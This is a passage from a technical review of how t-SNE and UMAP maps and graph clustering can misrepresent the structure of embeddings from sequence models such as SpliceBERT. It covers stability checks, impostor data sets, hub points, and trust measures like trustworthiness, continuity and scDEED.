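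Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning on millions of primary RNA sequences from 72 vertebrates*, kept the map and the clustering separate. Their model, SpliceBERT, learned to predict hidden bases in RNA. They wanted to know whether its embeddings distinguish real splice sites, where a cell cuts RNA, from decoys that look similar. The stretch of RNA that the cell removes nearly always starts with the bases GT and ends with AG, so they used only decoys with the same two bases to keep the clusters from simply reflecting that pattern.

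For each of the four groups (real and decoy GT, real and decoy AG) they sampled 5,000 sites. They joined the 512-number vectors of the two bases into one vector of 1,024 numbers and reduced it to 128 with PCA. They drew the sites with UMAP but clustered them with Leiden, specifically because of UMAP's known drawbacks. The NMI between the clusters and the real-or-decoy labels was as follows:

| Representation | GT sites | AG sites |
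|---|---|---|
| SpliceBERT, trained on 72 vertebrates | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| SpliceBERT-human, trained on human RNA only | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| DNABERT | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| One-hot encoding, no network | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The first two models have the same design, so the difference between them probably comes from the training data. The comparison with DNABERT is weaker. Chen and colleagues suggest that DNABERT's tokens, which are overlapping blocks of bases, produce more clusters, and extra clusters lower the NMI. For the same reason, SpliceBERT's NMI of 0.31 may understate how well its clusters match the labels.

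In a harder test, separating strong from weak splice sites, SpliceBERT scored 0.20 and 0.21. For branchpoints, another signal that cells use in splicing, it scored only 0.090, barely above the 0.087 of one-hot encoding. Pretraining still helped with branchpoints. After further training on labelled examples, the pretrained model reached an average precision of 0.745, compared with 0.661 for the same network without pretraining. A model can therefore learn something useful about a feature even if its embeddings don't cluster by it.

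### Checking stability

A cluster that disappears when the analyst changes the seed or leaves out a few sequences is poor evidence of what the model has learned. To test for this, an analyst can draw a random 80 per cent of the sequences, rebuild the neighbour graph, cluster again, and compute the ARI between the new and original clusterings on the sampled sequences. Repeating this 50 or 100 times gives a range of values. A high average can hide one unstable cluster, so it also helps to record how often each cluster's members stay together.

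Repeating the clustering with a new seed shows how much the clusters depend on the algorithm's randomness, and resampling the data also shows how much they depend on the particular sample. If the analyst clustered a UMAP projection, each repeat should include a new projection. Herrmann and colleagues made 25 projections of their six-point example at each setting. With the fewest neighbours, DBSCAN found the right clusters at radii from 0.79 to 20.94 on average, but only from 1.16 to 4.57 in the worst run.

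The resolution needs similar treatment. Coda and colleagues varied it from 0.025 to 1.5 across two data sets, and on the digits the number of clusters ranged from 4 to 24. No single number is right for every purpose, since a digit can have several handwriting styles. But a group that appears only in a narrow range of resolutions is less reliable than one that persists across a wide range.

Even perfect stability does not show that the groups are separate. Suppose the embeddings are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With k set to 2, k-means cuts the line near 0.5 in almost every run and every large sample. The cut reduces the inertia by 75 per cent, and the average silhouette score is about 0.63, higher than the score for the two real classes in the six-point example.

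Leiden does the same with a continuous graph, because a cut that breaks few links can raise modularity even where there is no gap. If 1,000 points form a ring, each linked to the next, cutting the ring into ten equal arcs breaks only ten links and gives a modularity of 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 at a resolution of 1. The best score comes from about 32 arcs at that resolution and about 63 at a resolution of 4. The ring has no clusters, so the number found in it depends only on the resolution.

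HDBSCAN can label such data as noise, but it can also turn chance variations in density into clusters. *Dissecting stellar populations with manifold learning I* (2025), an astronomy paper, addresses this by testing the whole procedure on noise. It generates 1,000 data sets that contain only noise, projects each one, tunes HDBSCAN on it in the usual way, and records how persistent the resulting clusters are. It then uses these values as a baseline for judging the clusters in its star data.

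The same test would suit sequence embeddings. One possible baseline is a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings. It is fairly weak, because embeddings that form a curved continuum could also beat it. A more direct check is to compare the original-space density of points between two clusters with the density inside them. If the two are similar, the boundary is probably arbitrary.

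### Clustering first and embedding afterwards

t-SNE and UMAP form groups and arrange them in one process, so it is hard to tell which features of the map come from which step. Coda and colleagues propose doing the steps separately. First, the analyst clusters the data in the original space by any method. Second, each cluster gets its own two-dimensional layout, for example from PCA. Third, the program arranges these layouts on the page by shifting, rotating and reflecting them, without changing any distance inside a cluster. It tries to make the distance between points in different clusters equal to their original distance multiplied by a number α.

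With α at 1, the clusters may overlap because a plane has too little room for them. A larger α spreads them out. The white space between them is still artificial, but it comes from a single parameter that the researcher can report with the map.

On the digits, Coda and colleagues measured how well the map preserved the order of distances between classes. The rank correlation was 0.73 for their method, 0.59 for t-SNE and 0.57 for UMAP. Their method kept 37 per cent of each point's 30 nearest neighbours, compared with 41 per cent for t-SNE and 40 per cent for UMAP. On the mouse brain cells, their method's rank correlation was 0.86, higher than t-SNE's 0.59 but lower than plain PCA's 0.94.

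The method depends on its first step, clustering. If the algorithm cuts a continuum into ten pieces, the map will show ten pieces, and a large α will put gaps between them. Coda and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the data too finely can introduce false clusters. In their map of cells from lab-grown human brain tissue, the same 13 clusters look like stages of a connected process at low values of α and are all clearly separate only at α = 4.

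## What the map distorts

The white space on a t-SNE or UMAP map comes partly from the layout rules. A map can therefore show a false positive, a cluster that looks clearly separate but is weakly separated or absent in the original space. It can also produce a false negative by failing to separate a group that is well separated in the original space. Mathematicians first proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain them. Later work proved that inferring clusters in the data from clusters on the map can fail badly.

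### When t-SNE is certain to show clusters

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that early exaggeration shrinks a cluster C to a small ball if the points start close together, the step size is in a suitable range, and every pair of points in the cluster has an affinity of at least

pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10n|C|)

where n is the number of points in the sample and |C| the number in the cluster. This is about a tenth of the affinity that the pair would have if every point divided its affinity equally among the members of its cluster. The proof leaves open the possibility that two balls land in the same place, though Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely from a random start.

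Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled this out under stricter conditions. For some positive number γ, each cluster needs a typical squared distance b such that:

- no two members have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ)
- each member has at least 51 per cent of its cluster within a squared distance of b
- points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger b

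With 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, the last factor is 1.92, so points in different clusters must be at least 1.39 times √b apart. No cluster can be much smaller than average, and the number of clusters must be far below the fifth root of n, which is about 16 for a million points. If the data meet these conditions, early exaggeration alone has at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a map on which any two members of a cluster are at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it.

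Groups can meet these conditions and still be weakly separated by other measures. Arora and colleagues require the centres of Gaussian groups in d dimensions to be about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while each group's radius is about d^(1/2). In 768 dimensions, these are 5.3 and 28. If the centres are 20 apart and each coordinate has a variance of 1 within a group, two points from the same group are typically 39.2 apart and two from different groups 44.0, which gives a silhouette score of only about 0.11.

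Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked whether real data meet the conditions. In the handwritten digits, 65 per cent of the pairs within a class had too little affinity for Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem at a perplexity of 30, and 14 per cent still did at 500. No data set they checked met Arora and colleagues' conditions for any γ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Part of the reason is that modern programs keep only 90 neighbours per point at a perplexity of 30, so at least 82 per cent of the pairs in a cluster of 1,000 sequences have an affinity of exactly zero. But t-SNE still separates the digits well, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and most good maps don't meet them.

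All these theorems start from clustered data and draw a conclusion about the map, but a researcher looking at a map of embeddings needs to draw a conclusion about the data. Linderman and Steinerberger offer one such inference: if the data are clustered and a map made with suitable settings shows k clusters, the data have exactly k clusters. However, the researcher often wants to find out whether the data are clustered at all, which this inference assumes.

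### The same map from strong and weak clusters

In the earlier three-neighbour example, a point had neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and t-SNE gave them affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Adding 100 to each squared distance puts the neighbours at distances of about 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, which are almost equal. But the addition only multiplies each exponential in the affinity formula by a constant:

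exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 100) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−100 / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The same factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The shares are unchanged at every width, so the program chooses the same width for a given perplexity. Any map that fits the old data therefore fits the new data equally well.

Vectors with the new distances always exist. One way to build them is to add one coordinate per point, equal to √50 for that point and 0 for every other point. Any two points then differ by √50 in two of the added coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

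The silhouette score, by contrast, falls sharply. A point at distance 1 from its own cluster and 4 from the next has a score of (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes them 101 and 116, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.77 and the score drops to about 0.07. Adding 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 0.007.

Bergam and colleagues proved that for any data set and any ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set whose average silhouette score is ε times the original's and for which t-SNE can converge to exactly the same maps, at every perplexity. A map with perfectly separate clusters can therefore come from data with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero.

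They showed this with gene activity in 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. To make the impostor, they computed all the squared distances between cells, scaled them so that the largest was ε, and added 1 to each. They then used multidimensional scaling, which recovers coordinates from distances, to find matching vectors. If ε is 0.01, every squared distance lies between 1 and 1.01, and no cell can have a silhouette score above 0.005. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor were almost impossible to tell apart.

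Whether the impostor's clusters are false depends on what counts as a cluster. Every cell in the impostor has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the real data. If a cluster is any set of points that are closer to one another than to the rest, even slightly, the map is right about both data sets. It is wrong about the impostor only if the points must be much closer to one another, which is what many readers will take wide white space to mean.

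t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can also be useful. Independent noise in many coordinates adds roughly such a constant, so t-SNE can pick out groups that the noise has nearly hidden. Bergam and colleagues mapped two Gaussian groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the map looked much the same throughout, even though the distances between points became nearly equal. A low silhouette score in the original space therefore does not by itself show that a group on the map is an artefact.

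Reducing the vectors with PCA first makes the invariance only approximate, because the added distance is spread over as many directions as there are points, and PCA drops most of them. Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from inputs with very different silhouette scores.

### UMAP has almost the same blind spot

Adding a constant c to every distance leaves UMAP's weights unchanged, as in the earlier example of neighbours at 101, 102 and 103. UMAP computes its default starting positions from the same weighted graph, so they do not change either. But the silhouette score does change. If a point is at distance 1 from its own cluster and 4 from the other, adding c = 100 makes those distances 101 and 104, and the point's score falls from 0.75 to 0.03.

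Adding a constant to the squared distances changes UMAP's weights only slightly. For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, adding 100 to the squares changes the weights from 1, 0.41 and 0.17 to about 1, 0.46 and 0.13, and a larger constant would hardly change them further. The order of the neighbours also stays the same, and the graph affects the layout more than the exact weights do. Consistent with this, when Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and the impostor dataset, both maps showed much the same clusters in different positions.

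### Different maps from nearly equal data

Bergam and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any two maps t-SNE can produce for n points, however different, can come from nearly identical data sets. The corresponding squared distances in the two data sets can differ by less than 1 per cent, or by less than any other percentage above zero.

The proof relies on the fact that t-SNE produces the same map when the data are rescaled or the same constant is added to every squared distance. Each of the two data sets can therefore be shrunk until its internal differences are tiny, and 1 can then be added to its squared distances. Both end up almost indistinguishable from a set of points that are all exactly 1 apart. In a demonstration with 200 such points, changing the distances by at most 1 per cent produced strikingly different maps, and UMAP was just as unstable.

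The distances in these examples differ so little that a 1 per cent change replaces everything the map could show, so the result does not imply that a 1 per cent error can scramble a map of well-separated clusters. The theorem also proves only that misleading data sets exist. Bergam and colleagues chose their perturbations deliberately. When Wattenberg and colleagues mapped random points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian, whose distances are also nearly equal, they got a fairly even cloud at a perplexity of 30. How much this instability matters for a set of sequence embeddings depends on how much the distances between them vary, which a researcher can check with a histogram.

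### Gaps in continuous data

False gaps can also appear when the distances vary a lot. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, studied what t-SNE's loss becomes as the number of points grows and each point's neighbourhood shrinks. When both the data and the map are one-dimensional, one smooth map minimises the limiting loss, but so do infinitely many maps with breaks in them. t-SNE can therefore cut a continuous line in many places without increasing this loss.

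A rough calculation shows why cutting continuous data barely raises the t-SNE loss. Suppose 10,000 embeddings lie along a line, each linked to the seven nearest on either side. Cutting the line between two neighbours stretches 28 of the 70,000 links. In t-SNE, a link of length d adds log(1 + d²) to the attractive part of the loss, so a gap of 50 adds about 7.8 for each stretched link, or 0.003 averaged over all the links. In SNE, a link adds d², and the average would rise by 1.0. Because the t-SNE term grows so slowly with distance, the method can put white space between real clusters, but it can also split data that has no clusters.

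Calder and colleagues found that the limiting loss has no minimiser when the data has more dimensions than the map, which is the usual case. They did not determine whether a map of a very large sample converges, or what it would converge to.

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of break by adding a single new point to a finished t-SNE map. They kept the rest of the map fixed and computed where t-SNE would put the point as it moved from the centre of one group to the centre of another. The point would move smoothly across a PCA plot, but its best position on a t-SNE map can jump, which leaves no place for intermediate cases. On a map of image embeddings from ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, images whose classification by the network was ambiguous lay inside well-separated clusters, so the classes looked more distinct than they were. A map of DNA embeddings could hide sequences intermediate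 between two classes in the same way.

### Clusters that the map hides

A single extra point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of the data, the clusters disappeared. A PCA plot of the same points hardly changed.

High-dimensional geometry explains this. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points from the same group are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the average. The new point is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. A rough calculation gives it about half of each point's affinity at a perplexity of 30. Lower perplexities give it an even larger share. The width also has to grow to reach the required perplexity, so the rest of the affinity spreads more evenly over both groups.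 Bergam and colleagues call such a point a hub and describe it as gluing the clusters together.

The effect persisted with 5,000 points. UMAP reacted less to a single hub, but several of them changed the shapes of its clusters considerably.

Text embeddings were also vulnerable. Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa to embed 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics as vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 artificial points near the middle of the data halved the map's silhouette score for the topics. These points were chosen to distort the map, but sequence data might contain natural hubs. Mean pooling removes more individual detail from long sequences than from short ones, so the embeddings of long sequences may lie closer to the overall average. Counting how often each sequence appears among other sequences' nearest neighbours would help identify hubs. If a few appear hundreds of times in a graph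 with 15 links per point, it is worth redrawing the map without them.

t-SNE can also miss clusters without any hub. Yang and colleagues collected five data sets, with between 58,000 and 11 million points, whose affinity tables had a clear block for each cluster when they sorted the rows by cluster. The t-SNE maps did not show these clusters. Three looked like a single diamond of many small fragments, and the other two like a ball and a tangle of hair.

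On the three smallest data sets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, other curves for the map affinities and better optimisation methods, but none of these revealed the main clusters. One optimiser reached a lower loss on all three without producing a better map, while another method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly even though its maps had a higher t-SNE loss. The problem therefore seems to be the loss itself, at least for these three. For the two largest data sets, the learning rate may be a simpler explanation. The standard rate is too low for a million points or more, and Yang and colleagues did not repeat those runs with a higher one.

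### Outliers, areas and density

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty band between it and all the other points by the diameter of the others (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). This ratio has no upper limit in the original data, but on a t-SNE map of many points it cannot exceed about 3.3, regardless of the input.

t-SNE limits how far a point can sit from the rest of the map. In the original space, each point's affinities add up to at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of points. On the map, a distant point's affinities shrink with the square of its distance. When the gap is three times the diameter of the rest of the map, they add up to at most about 1/(5n), so attraction outweighs repulsion and pulls the point back.

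In practice, the number rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP also hid outliers and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE usually left them at the edges. A corrupted or contaminating sequence with a very unusual embedding may therefore look like an ordinary cluster member, but the distance to its nearest neighbour in the original space would reveal it.

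The areas of clusters on the map are misleading because both methods adjust to the local spacing of the points. *ScaleMAP* (Poorna and Cicerone, 2026) tested UMAP on artificial shapes. UMAP drew three crosses of the same size at sizes proportional to the number of points in each. It drew three round groups with equal numbers of points but different spreads at the same size. A large cluster on a map of embeddings may therefore mean only that the sample contained many sequences of that kind.

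Poorna and Cicerone also compared each point's typical distance to its neighbours in the original space with that distance on the map. On images of clothing, a straight-line fit between the logarithms of the two distances explained only 5 per cent of the variance for UMAP. DensMAP, a variant that adds a penalty for mismatched density, reached 58 per cent, but 3.5 per cent of its points had lost all their original neighbours, compared with 0.1 per cent for UMAP. ScaleMAP instead rescales the map distances by the original spacing, and reached 51 per cent with 0.2 per cent of points misplaced in this way. DensMAP rewards a correlation between the logarithms, but *DR-SNE* (2026) points out that this correlation can stay high even when the map systematically exaggerates the differences in density.

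A map that loses density can also lose sparse connections. In data on 264,824 immune cells, ScaleMAP showed a thin bridge between monocytes and neutrophils, two cell types with a common precursor. Poorna and Cicerone confirmed the connection by tracing nearest neighbours in the original space. UMAP did not show the bridge at any of four n_neighbors settings from 10 to 60. If only a few intermediate cases connect the embeddings of two kinds of sequence, a UMAP map could easily make them look unconnected.

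### Why two dimensions are usually too few

Better software can fix only some of these problems, because a plane has too little room for most neighbour graphs. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) defines a graph as preserved if, for some radius r, linked points lie less than r apart on the map and unlinked points lie at least αr apart. When α is 1, linking every pair closer than r recovers the whole graph, while a smaller α allows some overlap between the distances of linked and unlinked pairs. The definition sets no other limit on how distorted the distances between unlinked points can be.

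The number of dimensions provably has to grow with log n for all but a tiny fraction of the possible graphs on n points, even with overlap. For graphs in which every point has the same small number of links, the number typically has to grow almost as fast, in proportion to log n / log log n.

The core of the argument is that a flat map doesn't have enough room for the points. Suppose 10,000 points have 16 random links each. You can get from any point to any other in about five steps, so a faithful map with α = 1 must fit all the points in a disc of radius 5r. But you can pick at least 589 points with no links between them, since each pick rules out only itself and its 16 neighbours. Those 589 must all be at least r apart, and the disc has room for only about 110 such points.

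It is less clear how far this applies to real embeddings. A typical graph in the first theorem links about half of all pairs, which would give each of 10,000 points some 5,000 neighbours instead of 15. The theorem's explicit bound also grows slowly, with log n, and for α = 1 it is only 1.9 dimensions for 10,000 points. The plane counts as 3 on the measure of dimension that Snoeck and colleagues use, so the bound excludes it only above about a million points. If the map has to be an ordinary Euclidean space, the bound for α = 1 is much stricter, about n/15, or 666 dimensions for 10,000 points, but that result does not extend to graphs with few links per point.

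Random links are also a poor model of similarity. Two sequences that are neighbours of a third are likely to be neighbours of each other, so five steps through a real neighbour graph may cover only a small region. Snoeck and colleagues note that chains, rings and fully linked groups fit into a few dimensions, but they leave open what happens when the data lie on a smooth surface. A two-dimensional surface might fit on a page with little loss, but a ten-dimensional one could not, for the same reason that t-SNE has a crowding problem. Embeddings probably fall between random graphs and simple surfaces, but where they fall needs to be measured.

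Snoeck and colleagues also considered graphs with built-in clusters, where links are more common within clusters than between them. The required dimension still grows with log n unless nearly every pair within a cluster is linked. This is compatible with the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, which covers whole clusters and not each point's neighbours. A map can place every promoter in one cluster and every coding sequence in another, and still misrepresent which promoters are most alike.

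### Reading the features of a map

The table applies to standard t-SNE and UMAP maps.

| Feature of the map | What a reader can infer | What a reader cannot infer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate islands | The neighbour graph may have few links between these groups | That the groups are far apart relative to their spread, or that no intermediate cases exist |
| No visible islands | The layout found no clear division at these settings | That the original vectors have no clusters |
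| Width of a gap | Very little, since it depends on the method, exaggeration and starting positions | How different the two groups are |
| Area of an island | Roughly how many points it contains | How varied its members are |
| Density of points | Little, unless the method preserves density | Whether the original vectors are tightly packed |
| Outlying position | The point may be worth checking | How extreme it is, or that points inside islands are ordinary |

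## Measuring how far a map can be trusted

Some maps distort their data much more than others, and researchers can measure the distortion. But the usual measures test different properties and can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Single-cell biologists disagreed about whether t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary, largely because they disagreed about which measures to use.

### What the measures test

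For a point i, let N be the set of its k nearest points in the original space and M the set of its k nearest points on the map. The simplest measure is the share of neighbours kept, or neighbour recall:

|N ∩ M| / k

One measure of how far a map can be trusted is the share of a point's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its k nearest on the map, averaged over all points. For example, in a sample of ten sequences that includes one promoter, the other nine can be numbered by their original distance from the promoter, from 1 for the nearest to 9 for the farthest. If k is 3 and the promoter's nearest points on the map are 1, 3 and 8, two of its three original neighbours are preserved, and its share is 0.67.

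The share would be the same if the map had put 4 next to the promoter instead of 8, though 4 only just misses the original top three. Trustworthiness takes this difference into account. It penalises each false neighbour j by the amount by which its original rank r(i, j) exceeds k:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

Here n is the number of points, and the inner sum covers the points in M that are not in N. For the promoter, sequence 8 adds a penalty of 5. The worst possible neighbours (sequences 7, 8 and 9) would add 15 in total, so the promoter's own trustworthiness is 1 − 5/15 = 0.67. If sequence 4 replaced sequence 8, it would be 0.93.

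Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces swapped, so it penalises true neighbours that the map has moved away. If sequence 2 is now the promoter's fourth nearest point on the map, the penalty is 1 and the continuity is 0.93.

Flattening a globe shows why both measures are useful. Cutting it open along the Pacific separates Alaska from Siberia, which lowers continuity, while squashing it flat without a cut puts opposite sides of the world on top of each other, which lowers trustworthiness. A false gap through a real group of sequences is like the cut, but only the points near it lose neighbours, so the average continuity over a whole map may hardly change.

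In a large sample, trustworthiness can also be high when the map has kept none of the true neighbours. For example, with 10,000 points and k set to 15, trustworthiness is 0.95 if every point's map neighbours rank about 500th by distance from it in the original space. A random arrangement would score about 0.5.

Distance correlation is the ordinary correlation between the original distances d and the map distances δ over all pairs of points:

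Σ(d − d̄)(δ − δ̄) / √(Σ(d − d̄)² Σ(δ − δ̄)²)

In a sample with ten classes of equal size, 90 per cent of the pairs join points from different classes, so the result mostly reflects how the map arranges the classes. A map can score well on this measure even if it scrambles the neighbours within each class.

Measuring class preservation requires labels. The usual measure, neighbour accuracy, is the share of points whose class matches the most common class among their k nearest points on the map. If sequences 1 and 3 are promoters and 8 is coding sequence, the most common class among the three is still the right one, despite the false neighbour.

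| Measure | What a high value shows | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbours kept | A point's nearest points on the map are its true nearest neighbours | No |
| Trustworthiness | Points that look close are at least roughly close | No |
| Continuity | Points that are close have stayed close | No |
| Distance correlation | Pairs far apart on the map tend to be far apart in the original space | No |
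| Neighbour accuracy | Points lie among others of their own class | Yes |

### The elephant

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that biologists should stop relying on these maps. They built a neural network called Picasso that arranges cells in any shape the user chooses while keeping some of the distances between them, and used it to draw an elephant. They compared the elephant with t-SNE, UMAP and two-dimensional PCA on three data sets: mouse embryos grown outside the uterus, cells from the mouse motor cortex, and neurons from the mouse hypothalamus.

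One correlation compared the distances between cell types in the original space with those in the map, and another compared the spread within each type. In all three data sets, the elephant-shaped map did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the first and better than both on the second. It was also comparable to densMAP, the variant of UMAP that tries to preserve density.

Their other tests covered more data sets. For each cell type, they ranked the other types by average distance, and the rankings on the maps correlated with the original rankings at 0.4 or less. They also compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before (N) and after (M) projection, using the Jaccard distance, 1 − |N ∩ M| / |N ∪ M|. The average Jaccard distance was consistently above 0.7 for t-SNE and UMAP, where 0.7 means that a cell has kept about 14 of its 30 neighbours.

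One of their examples shows how this can mislead. Two programs for removing technical differences between data sets had mixed two sets of pancreas cells about equally well in the original space, but on the UMAP maps, one program's output looked well mixed and the other's looked unmixed. Someone who compares two DNA models by how well their maps mix related species could make the same mistake.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant results on the same three data sets but objected that both correlations measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They added four measures. On one, neighbour accuracy, t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90 per cent, while PCA and the elephant scored below 62 per cent. On another, t-SNE and UMAP kept 15 to 40 per cent of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and the elephant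 kept less than 5 per cent.

The other two measures test whether cell types form separate clusters on the map. t-SNE and UMAP beat PCA and the elephant by more than 0.3 on the silhouette score and by more than 0.25 on adjusted mutual information, a version of NMI corrected for chance.

The two sides roughly agree on how many neighbours the maps lose, but Chari and Pachter compare the maps with a perfect one, while Lause and colleagues compare them with other two-dimensional maps. t-SNE and UMAP do well by the second standard. In a sample of 10,000 cells, random placement would keep only 0.1 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours.

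The elephant is good evidence against reading the distances between islands, or the spread within them, from a t-SNE or UMAP map. But Lause and colleagues' neighbour results show that the maps are not arbitrary, and even in the elephant, only the outline is unrelated to the data.

The class measures are weaker evidence. The cell-type labels came from clustering, so they may favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues addressed this by simulating data with known classes, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. But a simulation with real classes cannot show how often the maps separate classes that do not exist. The silhouette scores were also much higher on the maps than in the original space. Lause and colleagues take this to mean that high-dimensional distances are unreliable, but a map that exaggerates clusters would also raise the scores, as Bergam and colleagues' impostor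 data showed.

The two studies disagree about how well a cell's neighbours on a map predict its label. Lause and colleagues found that neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps predicted cell type at least as well as neighbours in the original space. Chari and Pachter, who used 50 neighbours instead of ten and a partly different collection of data sets, found that prediction was consistently worse in two dimensions. In one of their data sets, the labels were drug treatments recorded by DNA barcodes, so they did not come from clustering. Labels such as "promoter" usually come from genome annotation and are similarly independent of the embeddings, so Chari and Pachter's result may be the better guide for sequence models.

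*The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention* (Herring and Lister, 2025), a conference abstract, applies Chari and Pachter's word "specious" to the neighbour measures. There is some reason to be careful with these measures, because Chari and Pachter found that PCA with many more than two dimensions also lost many of the original neighbours, especially in large data sets. If hundreds of points are almost equally close, noise partly decides which ten are nearest, and no method should be expected to keep them all. One way to estimate a realistic maximum is to split the coordinates of the embeddings into two random halves and count how many of each point's nearest neighbours are the same in both.

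### Finding the distorted points

An average over the whole map does not show which clusters to distrust. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, introduced a program that tests each cell separately:

1. Take the half of the sample nearest to the cell in the original space, in order of original distance, and list how far away each of these cells is on the map.
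2. Take the half nearest to the cell on the map, in order of map distance, and list those map distances.
3. Correlate the two lists. The result is the cell's reliability score.
4. Shuffle each gene's values among the cells, which destroys the real relationships. Make a map of the shuffled data and compute the scores again.
5. Label a cell dubious if its score is no higher than the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it is at least as high as the 95th.

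For sequence embeddings, the analyst would shuffle each coordinate instead of each gene.

With only four cells in each list, the second list might be 1, 2, 3, 4. If the cell's true neighbours, from nearest to farthest, lie at map distances of 1, 3, 2 and 4, the map has swapped the second and third, and the score is 0.8. If they lie at 9, 1, 8 and 2, the map has placed the nearest and third nearest far away, and the score is −0.44.

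Xia and colleagues applied this to a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. At the original perplexity of 40, 4.77 per cent of the cells were dubious. One type of neuron formed two clusters, although gene activity hardly differed between them, and one of the clusters was made up of dubious cells. The program then searched for the perplexity with the fewest dubious cells and found 230, close to the 1 per cent of the sample size that Kobak and Berens recommend. At that perplexity, the two clusters merged and 0.51 per cent of the cells were dubious.

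The new map also merged five neuron subtypes into one cluster. Xia and colleagues defend the merger because a measure of cluster purity fell only slightly, from an average of 0.768 to 0.744. But the list-based score is not well suited to detecting a loss of fine detail. Each list for the *Hydra* data has about 12,500 entries, and a cell's 15 nearest neighbours make up about 0.1 per cent of them, so a map could scramble those neighbours and still get a high score. It makes sense to also report the share of nearest neighbours that the map preserves.

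The dubious label is also lenient, because a cell gets it only if it scores worse than nearly all the shuffled cells. On a UMAP map of 29,297 lung cells, 3.14 per cent were dubious, but only 50.71 per cent were trustworthy. The other 46 per cent had scores within the usual range for shuffled data, so the share of trustworthy cells is more informative than the share of dubious ones.

The distortions package, described in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, looks for links between neighbours that are unusually long on the map. It sorts the links into bins by original length and finds the median map length in each bin. Suppose the median in one bin is 0.5 and the middle half of the lengths spans 0.2. If the threshold is three times that span above the median, any link longer than 1.1 is an outlier. The program flags a point if more than a chosen share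 of its links are outliers, and draws those links when the user hovers over it. Because it compares links with one another, it could miss a distortion that affects most of them equally.

The package also estimates how much the map stretches the space around each point in each direction and draws the result as an ellipse. A circle means equal stretching in all directions, and a large ellipse means the map has spread out the points there.

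On 2,000 of the *Hydra* cells, the package showed a trade-off that would not be visible in a single score. At a perplexity of 80, the broken neighbourhoods lay in the gaps between clusters, which suggests that some cell types blend into each other more than the map shows. At 500, the main types overlapped more, but cells around the edge had neighbours on the opposite side of the map. Both maps were wrong in places, so knowing where each one fails is more useful than looking for a single best perplexity.

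Neither program shows whether the problem lies in the neighbour graph or in the layout. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* separates the two by scoring the graph before the layout is computed. A point's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label. If a promoter has links of weight 0.5 and 0.3 to other promoters and one of weight 0.2 to a coding sequence, its precision is 0.8. Recall measures whether points with the same label are connected. In its least demanding form, a point's recall is 1 if it can reach every other point with its label by a path that passes only through points with that label.

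If a class has low scores, the layout was unlikely to show it as a separate group. If the scores are high but the map splits the class, the layout probably caused the split. In data on nerve fibres in the brain, UMAP drew one class in two pieces with another class between them. The recall for that class was very high, and a second run with the same settings drew it in one piece, so the split was an artefact. Precision was lower for some points where the two classes met, which showed that the classes really were close.

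The same scores can show that labels do not match the groups in the data. In recordings of six human activities, one activity was almost separate in the graph, with 97 per cent of its link weight inside its own class. The other five formed two mixed groups, so changing the layout could not have produced six clean clusters.

### How researchers use the maps

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers that propose tools for exploring data visually, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. It sorts the uses into seven tasks and, based on earlier evaluations, judges t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. It judges PCA and multidimensional scaling better for the other four tasks, which are comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, cluster density and class separation.

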